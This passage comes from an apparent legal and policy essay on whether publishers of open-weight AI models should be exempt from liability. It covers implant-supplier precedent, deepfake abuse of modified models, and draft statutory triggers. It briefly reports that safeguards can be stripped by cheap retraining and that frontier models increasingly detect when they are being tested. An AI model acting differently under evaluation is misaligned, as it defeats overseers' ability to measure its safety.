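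Suppliers' own research did not suffer. Their patenting of the affected materials showed no significant decline, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of the market for those materials. Galasso and Luo (2022) report the same contrast in the published version of the study. A large AI company might react similarly, continuing to train models for its paid service but no longer giving the weights away. The people who build on open weights would then bear most of the loss.

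Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, in which greater liability risk was associated with more research spending or more patenting on average, so their study is not a general argument against liability. Liability gives firms a reason to invent safer designs as well as to avoid risky ones. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost implants cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but this figure does not fully account for the injuries avoided because fewer new devices reached the market.

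Lawsuits can also affect product launches more than research. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) combined records of product liability suits with data on new products from leading device firms. They found that firms, including those that had not been sued, introduced fewer new products in the categories where suits occurred. They found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting.

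### The 1998 exemption for suppliers

Congress responded to the shortage of materials with the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. Under the Act, a supplier of raw materials or components is generally liable to a patient only if it also made or sold the implant, or if what it supplied did not meet the contract or agreed specifications. The supplier can ask the court to dismiss the case at the start, and the claimant usually cannot demand the supplier's documents while the court decides. Early dismissal matters because suppliers have to pay to defend even the cases they win, and DuPont spent its $40 million on cases it mostly won.

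The Act does not fully protect careless suppliers. After a judgment against the manufacturer, the court can bring a dismissed supplier back into the case if the supplier's negligence or intentional wrongdoing helped cause the harm and the victim is unlikely to collect full damages from the other defendants. The court can also treat a supplier as the manufacturer if an affiliate under common ownership or control made the implant but cannot pay.

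Implant patenting recovered four to five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo consider this evidence only suggestive, because implant makers had also found other materials and offered suppliers better insurance.

The Act is a useful precedent for variant B, where volunteers supply a general-purpose component and an integrator designs and sells the product. It is a much weaker precedent for exempting the volunteers in variant A. The Act normally requires the patient to sue the manufacturer as well, and in variant A the agent has no manufacturer other than the volunteers. Unlike DuPont, those volunteers also designed a finished product, a ready-made home agent.

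### What outsiders can learn from open models

Supporters of exemptions argue that open models make AI safer because independent researchers can examine them. Concordia AI and Z.AI note that some research into how models work internally needs direct access to the weights. Researchers with the weights can also test what an attacker could do with an altered copy. A company that offers its model only through a website can refuse such access or withdraw it.

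Researchers benefit less if the publisher releases only the weights, and the documentation often adds little. Chae and colleagues found that about a quarter of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had no specific safety information in their documentation. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. Safety sections often gave general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing any tests. Releasing weights with such a warning still helps researchers, but less than the usual arguments for open source suggest.

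A company can also support research without letting everyone download its model, for example by giving vetted researchers access to the weights. That preserves much of the benefit, although the company chooses who examines its work. Universities have more to lose from liability because they normally share results by publishing them. Cautious lawyers may discourage publication even when a lawsuit is unlikely, as Wernick and Meding fear they will under the AI Act.

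Liability could also leave the field to a few large firms that can afford lawyers and insurance. The implant study gives this argument some support. Patenting fell among firms of every size, but less among the six largest patent holders, which could more easily offer suppliers insurance and favourable contracts.

The argument is weaker for exempting large publishers. Exempting a large company helps the small firms that build on its weights, but it also spares the company a cost that a small rival selling a closed product has to pay. Open weights probably do have economic benefits, but these are poorly measured. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of them, so they inferred the benefits from research on open science and open-source software.

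### Harm from models that nobody can recall

Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. The clearest evidence of harm so far is sexual images of real people made without their consent.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted models that people had adapted to depict particular individuals. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. They also labelled more than 15,000 variants of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were designed to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women.

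These figures count models and downloads, so they do not show how many images people made or how many were sexual. Many of the models' descriptions hinted at sexual use, although the sites' rules discouraged it.

For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) spent 41 days in early 2026 collecting posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people request sexual images of others. They identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos, more than half of which showed people who were not celebrities. A commercial detection tool attributed more than 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, another open model.

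The attributions are the tool's estimates, and one forum cannot represent all such abuse. Still, the study links openly released models to harm much more directly than download counts do. It does not show that their publishers were careless, which would depend on what they knew and could have done before release.

Closed services can cause the same harm. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, had produced an image. Around 3% of the conversations led to a sexualised image of a real person without their consent, and nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals.

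This is good evidence that keeping weights secret isn't enough to make a model safe, but it doesn't show that open release adds no harm. The two studies measured different things, so their rates aren't comparable. The victims' positions also differ. A person whom Grok depicted can identify a company that controls the service and has money to pay damages. A person depicted on 4chan may face an anonymous user, an anonymous person who modified the model, and a publisher that lost control of it years ago.

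The deepfake studies also complicate the choice between publisher and integrator, because a website that hosts modified models may be able to prevent harm more cheaply than either. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 of the labelled deepfake models on Hugging Face and nearly 1,900 on Civitai. One Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the models tagged "Celebrity", so banning a few users could have removed many of them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) cites a later policy update in which Civitai announced that it would remove content depicting real people. Such action helps, but Cui and colleagues warn that modified models are hard to remove from the internet permanently.

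### How far open models trail closed ones

An open release adds less risk if anyone can already do the same things with another model. Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore recommend comparing each release with existing tools. They also warn that small increases in risk can add up even if each release looks acceptable by itself.

Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Both groups have improved greatly since then, but in early December 2026 the best open-weight models, which come from Chinese laboratories, were still some months behind.

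Both sides can cite this gap between closed and open models. Supporters of exemptions can argue that open models rarely introduce a new danger, because a closed model usually had the same ability first. Opponents can argue that the first company to develop a dangerous ability can monitor its users and block some of them, and that this protection disappears when an open model catches up. The gap gives governments and software companies a few months to prepare, for example by fixing weaknesses found with the closed model. Courts work too slowly to use that time, so liability can help only if publishers expect it and act before release.

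Where the leading models are developed also limits what American or European liability rules can achieve. Judgments are hard to enforce against foreign developers, so strict rules could reduce open releases by companies the courts can reach while the most capable models remain available from elsewhere.

### Two opposed readings from 2026

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without a supervised alternative may move risk elsewhere without reducing it. People who cannot get a model legally may turn to informal copies or foreign providers, where regulators see less. The harm would be greatest in countries that cannot train advanced models. Gomes cites research finding public cloud computing regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the specialised chips needed for AI. For many of the others, downloading weights is one of the few ways to run a capable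 model under their own control.

Gomes supports the claim about displaced risk with evidence from related fields. American prosecutors uncovered a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. Both examples show that people get around bans, but neither concerns limits on publishing weights. They are also weaker evidence against liability than against bans, because liability lets a company publish if it accepts the cost of the harm.

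Gomes recommends that commercial distributors of open-weight models bear proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harm, not that everyone be exempt. Gomes accepts that liability does little about misuse by people who are not in business, and for those cases relies more on technical controls in the chips that run AI models. Most of these controls do not yet exist on the necessary scale.

Concordia AI and Z.AI accept many of the same benefits but draw a more cautious conclusion, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo the decision to open one. They recommend judging an open model by what a capable attacker could turn it into, and treating it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed model. In their view, a developer should suspend the release of a model that crosses certain limits, while models well below the frontier need only light measures, such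 as simple evaluations and community self-regulation.

Z.AI reportedly took a middle course with its GLM-5.3 model. Selected security partners tested it first, other users then got access through a hosted service, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI has a commercial interest in showing that open publishing can be responsible, and publishing the weights was as irreversible as in any other open release. But the delay gave testers a chance to find problems while the company could still correct them.

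The cautious reading is more convincing for the most capable models because a mistaken release may be permanent, whereas a delay usually makes users wait some months. Gomes's objection is stronger against a lasting ban, especially for countries with little computing power of their own. Neither work settles who should compensate a victim. Concordia AI and Z.AI describe responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question, and their voluntary framework gives an injured person no legal claim.

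### Hobbyists, universities and frontier companies

The table compares releases by hobbyists and universities with releases by companies whose models are among the most capable available.

| Argument | Hobby and university releases | Frontier company releases |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher cannot price or insure the risk | Holds for most hobbyists; weaker for universities, which can often buy insurance | Fails: the company has other income and can insure |
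| Integrators are better placed to test and pay | Holds if there is a solvent integrator | Holds for faults in the integrator's design; fails for dangers that only the developer could find or remove |
| Outsiders can study the model | Holds, especially if the data and code are public | Partly holds, but vetted access could provide much of the benefit |
| Liability would favour large firms | Plausible | Fails for the company itself; holds for small firms that rely on its weights |
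| Nobody can recall the weights | True, but the possible harm is usually limited | A serious objection to an exemption |
| The publisher gains commercially | Rarely applies | Usually applies |
| The victim has nobody to claim from | True, but suing a publisher without money would rarely help | Liability would give the victim a defendant who can pay |

The best remaining argument for exempting frontier companies is that other people benefit from their releases. A government could reward that benefit with research grants or subsidised computing. An exemption from damages instead puts the cost of the reward on injured people, including bystanders who never used the model.

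Universities are a mixed case. A university has more money than a hobbyist and can compare the cost of insurance with the value of a release. But it seldom earns anything from publishing a model with a paper, and readers of the paper may need the model to check the results.

A test based only on whether the publisher earns money would miss some dangerous releases. The makers of the "Celebrity" models on Civitai had received tips worth only about $1,500 in total, so many of them could probably call their work a hobby. A victim could still bring a fault-based claim, and someone who builds a model to produce sexual images of a named woman has a poor defence against it. A harder case is a volunteer who improves a frontier company's weights for a useful task and accidentally weakens their safeguards. The volunteer earns nothing from the release and may have been careful, but the modified model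 could be as dangerous as anything a company publishes.

A company can also publish a small model that does one harmless task, such as transcribing speech. It may pose no more risk than a university's model, so there is little reason to restrict its release. The company can still pay for the damage if the model is defective.

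## Drafting an exemption and testing it on cases

A statute meant to exempt hobbyists and universities, but not frontier companies, has to distinguish them in words that a court can apply. The drafter must decide what triggers the exemption, what liability it removes, what the publisher must do in return and who bears the loss instead. Enacted and proposed laws offer models for each choice.

### What triggers the exemption

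The simplest way to draft an exemption is to base it on the licence. Chinese legal scholars did this in a draft AI law of March 2024, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Article 95 exempts "free and open-source AI" from the entire law. It sets no other condition, so a company of any size could qualify with a model of any capability.

Choi objects in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that liability should not depend on openness at all. Choi traces the idea of special treatment for open source to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits. *Tainted Source Code* (2025) compares donated code with donated food and blood. Under judge-made law, a donor's generosity did not affect liability, but legislatures later added limited safe harbours. A 1996 federal act, for example, protects people who give food to non-profit organisations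 unless they are grossly negligent. The comparison supports a limited exemption written by a legislature and counts against assuming that anything labelled "open" is immune.

The EU's product liability directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and the AI Act uses the amount of training computation to decide which open models lose their exemption.

*Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* (2025), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, recommends "risk-tiered liability shields" in a single paragraph. Developers of lower-risk models, such as educational tools, could receive broad protection, including when third parties misuse their work. The proposal does not specify where the lower tier ends, what protection the higher tiers get or what developers must do to qualify. Gomes infers that riskier applications would get less protection, which is the natural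 reading, but a legislator would still have to write the rule. A later summary, *R Street suggests path for ‘navigating’ open-source AI debate*, recommends the shields "especially for lower-risk open-source AI projects" but adds no cut-off.

"Educational tools" also describes a use, and a general model published for tutoring can do many other things. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability model bill is based mainly on what a model can do. It excludes models designed and deployed only for "a single, well-defined task" in a constrained setting. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide by Concordia AI and Z.AI, sorts releases into green, yellow and red zones. A model belongs in the green zone, where full release is acceptable, only if the risk stays acceptable after somebody maliciously retrains it.

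### What the exemption removes

The narrowest exemptions, such as the AI Act's for general-purpose models, only reduce paperwork. The exemption in the product liability directive removes strict liability but still allows fault claims.

The broadest proposal comes from a second group of Chinese scholars. Zhou, Cao and colleagues, in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, published a complete model statute in June 2025. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, quotes its Article 83, which has two levels of protection:

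- People who provide "certain code modules necessary for AI development" free and open-source bear no legal liability if they clearly disclose the modules' functions and risks.
- People who provide AI itself on the same basis may have their liability reduced or waived. They must show that they have a compliance and governance framework that meets national standards and have adopted matching safety measures.

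Liability depends largely on whether weights count as "artificial intelligence" or as a "code module", a term Kazeeva lists among those the draft leaves unclear. If weights are a module, a frontier company could escape all liability by publishing a frank list of dangers. If they are AI, a hobbyist would need a governance framework that only an organisation is likely to have, and even then a court could refuse to reduce the damages. The second level therefore suits companies better than the volunteers who most need protection.

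The 2024 draft's exemption is narrower than it looks. Article 95 excludes free, open-source AI only from "this Law", so an injured person could presumably still sue under China's general tort and product liability rules. Article 90 makes the provider of a foundation model share liability if it knows, or should know, that others are using the model illegally and fails to act, but it exempts open-source models. Since Article 95 already excludes models that are both free and open-source, this second exemption seems to matter only for open-source models that are not free. It would protect even a publisher that knew about the abuse and kept promoting the download.

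An exemption that removes strict liability but keeps negligence avoids most of these problems. A volunteer doesn't have to insure against unknown faults, but can still owe damages for hiding a known one.

### What the publisher must do in return

The conditions should be light enough that the smallest publisher the legislature wants to keep would rather meet them than give up the protection. Documentation is a common condition, as in the RISE Act. For green-zone models, Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend documentation, basic safety practices and a feedback channel for reporting problems. A hobbyist can manage all of this, since the feedback channel can just be a monitored email address.

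Safety testing costs more, so it is a suitable condition only for the more capable models. The R Street Institute suggests a voluntary checklist of tests to run before release, with extra testing for uses such as running an energy grid. The checklist would become a condition of the exemption only if the statute required developers to complete it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, a bill on frontier models, shows how to limit duplication. A developer with a safety and security protocol counts as complying if it agrees to be bound by the EU's requirements under Article 56 of the AI Act, or makes a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Some requirements also do not apply if the developer expects the model not to differ materially from one it has already evaluated. This spares the developer from repeating every test after a small update, but relies on its own prediction. Concordia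 AI and Z.AI would instead require new tests of the affected parts after any material change to the training data, the architecture, the model's access to tools or the form of release.

A drafter must also decide what happens when a publisher breaks a condition. The fairer rule removes protection only for harm that the missing warning or test would probably have prevented. Removing the whole exemption would be harsh if the publisher had only replied late to an email.

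### Who carries the risk instead

If a business has built the model into a product, that business, the integrator, is the obvious party to hold liable. But people who download a model directly from volunteers have no integrator to claim against.

Insurance could cover some of them. Under Article 26 of the 2024 Chinese draft, the state encourages developers and providers to insure their AI products. Article 91 lets an injured person claim directly from the insurer, and the wrongdoer pays any shortfall. Under Article 44, the insurer may inspect the policyholder's safety arrangements and raise the premium or end the contract if the policyholder neglects them, so it does some of a regulator's work. But the draft does not require insurance, and an unpaid volunteer has little reason to buy it.

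Insurance may also be unavailable. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, raises the concern that AI companies could become uninsurable because juries may wrongly decide that a safer design was feasible. A statutory limit on damages makes losses easier for insurers to predict. Article 85 of the Chinese draft allows such limits for "critical" AI, unless the developer or provider acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

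A compensation fund can pay even when no publisher or integrator is liable. Article 8(5) of the EU directive lets member states set up such funds, preferably without public revenue, including for victims of insolvent businesses. A member state could also use its own law to create a fund for harm caused by software that the directive does not cover. The United States has run a comparable fund for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax on each dose.

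A compensation fund would have to be financed by businesses that profit from open models, because free downloads have no price to tax. Suppose that AI agents released by volunteers cause 20 injuries a year, each with recoverable losses of 43,000 euros. The fund would need 860,000 euros a year, plus its running costs. If integrators sell two million apps a year that contain open models, a levy of 43 cents on each would cover the compensation. But careful integrators would be paying for other people's mistakes, and volunteers would have no new reason to be careful. A fund therefore works best alongside negligence claims, with a right to recover its payments from anyone who was grossly careless.

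### Four triggers tested on four releases

Suppose a legislature wants to remove strict liability for releases by hobbyists and universities, but keep it for frontier companies and for people who strip out safeguards. The four releases are:

- **Hobbyist.** One person trains a small home agent with 10^21 operations and publishes it under the MIT License.
- **University.** A research group trains a model to read old manuscripts with 5 × 10^23 operations. It publishes the model with a paper, under a licence that allows only research.
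- **Company.** A business trains a frontier model with 4 × 10^25 operations and gives the weights away under the MIT License to attract customers for its hosting.
- **Modified copy.** An anonymous user retrains the company's weights to remove the safeguards, using very little computation, and uploads the result free under the same licence.

"Let through" means that the publisher is exempt, and "caught" means that it remains strictly liable.

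| Publisher is exempt if | Hobbyist | University | Company | Modified copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The licence permits any use | Let through | Caught (error) | Let through (error) | Let through (error) |
| The release is not commercial | Let through | Let through | Caught | Let through (error) |
| Its own training used under 10^25 operations | Let through | Let through | Caught | Let through (error) |
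| The model poses little risk of severe harm without its safeguards | Let through | Let through | Caught | Caught |

The licence trigger causes three of the five errors. The university does not qualify for the exemption because a research-only licence is not open-source, although the restriction makes the release no more dangerous. The company qualifies because its licence is permissive, but that gives no information about the publisher's business or the model's abilities. The modified copy also qualifies because the user inherited the company's licence.

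The commercial test sorts the first three releases correctly but misses the modified copy, because its maker earns nothing. The compute test also misses it, because removing safeguards takes so little computation. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten hostile training examples, costing less than $0.20, undermined a model's safety training. A drafter could add the original model's computation to the modifier's. That would catch the modified copy, but also a hobbyist who trained the same weights to write better Welsh.

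The risk trigger makes no errors here, partly because the table assumes that somebody has measured the risk correctly. Concordia AI and Z.AI warn that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that evaluation methods can make safeguards look more durable than they are. Testing also costs money, so if every publisher had to prove its model was safe, hobbyists and universities might fail to do so simply because they could not afford the tests. A statute can avoid this by presuming that models well below the frontier are low-risk.

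The table also leaves out an ordinary commercial model that injures somebody. If the company in variant C publishes a modest model that scalds its user, a trigger based on severe harm exempts the company, because the model could never cause a catastrophe. Exempting only releases that are both non-commercial and low-risk would deny that company the exemption and give the right result for all four test releases. This rule still treats some careful volunteers harshly, such as one who improves frontier weights for a useful task. It also does little for a victim who cannot identify who made the stripped copy.

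### Common drafting failures

Many drafts leave "open source" undefined. Article 94 of the 2024 Chinese draft defines AI, developers, providers and users, but not "open source", the term on which its exemption depends. Kazeeva criticises the AI Act's exemption for systems for the same omission, arguing that it encourages "openish" releases. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that the debate wrongly treats AI as either open or closed, a simplification inherited from software.

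Zhou and colleagues' model law does include a definition. Article 90 requires an open licence and accessible weights, accompanied by "appropriately disclosed" training data, full parameter descriptions or safety documents, depending on the model's technical characteristics. Kazeeva acknowledges that critics may find this vague, but defends it because it recognises degrees of openness and states what openness is for. That flexibility may suit a subsidy, but it is less suitable for a liability rule because volunteers need to know before they publish whether they are protected. A list of the files they must release would be clearer.

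A carelessly drafted commercial test can treat donations as commercial payments. Suppose a hobbyist receives 600 euros a year from grateful users and spends 900 euros on storage. A statute that denies the exemption to anyone who "receives payment in connection with" a model would make the hobbyist strictly liable, despite an annual loss of 300 euros. The drafter can specify that a donation counts as payment only if it buys something that other users do not get.

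A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10^24, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, developers may train harmless models that exceed it. Under Zhou and colleagues' proposal, a national authority would set and regularly update the computing standard for foundation models. Publishers would then need a rule that applies the standard in force on the release date, because a later update could otherwise remove protection from a model they cannot recall.

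If an exemption doesn't mention people who modify a model, courts have to guess who is liable for the altered copy. The Future of Life Institute's product liability model bill treats frontier developers as manufacturers "except where a third party has substantially altered the model". This protects developers from liability for other people's mistakes, but a broad reading would also protect them from liability for defects in the original weights. Concordia AI and Z.AI note that use restrictions do not reliably carry over when people upload modified versions, and safety warnings could be lost in the same way.

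A draft that avoids these failures could read as follows:

1. A publisher is not strictly liable for damage caused by an AI model or system that it releases free of charge and outside any business activity, if anyone may download the weights and instructions for research or wider use.
2. Donations do not make a release a business activity unless they buy something that other users do not get.
3. The exemption does not cover a model that, without its safeguards, would substantially help someone cause mass casualties or comparable harm. Models below a level that the regulator reviews every year are presumed to fall outside this exclusion. The level on the release date applies.
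4. The publisher must disclose the dangers it knows about and provide a contact for reports. If it fails to do so, it loses the exemption for any damage that this would probably have prevented.
5. Anyone who publishes an altered model must qualify separately. The original publisher's position depends only on faults in its own version.
6. Claims for negligence or intentional harm are unaffected.

The text does not use the term "open source", so it does not matter whether the university's research-only licence qualifies as open source. The volunteers in variants A, B and D are exempt, but the integrator, the company in variant C and the small firm remain strictly liable because they act in business. The user in variant A would still have to prove carelessness, unless the legislature also created a compensation fund.
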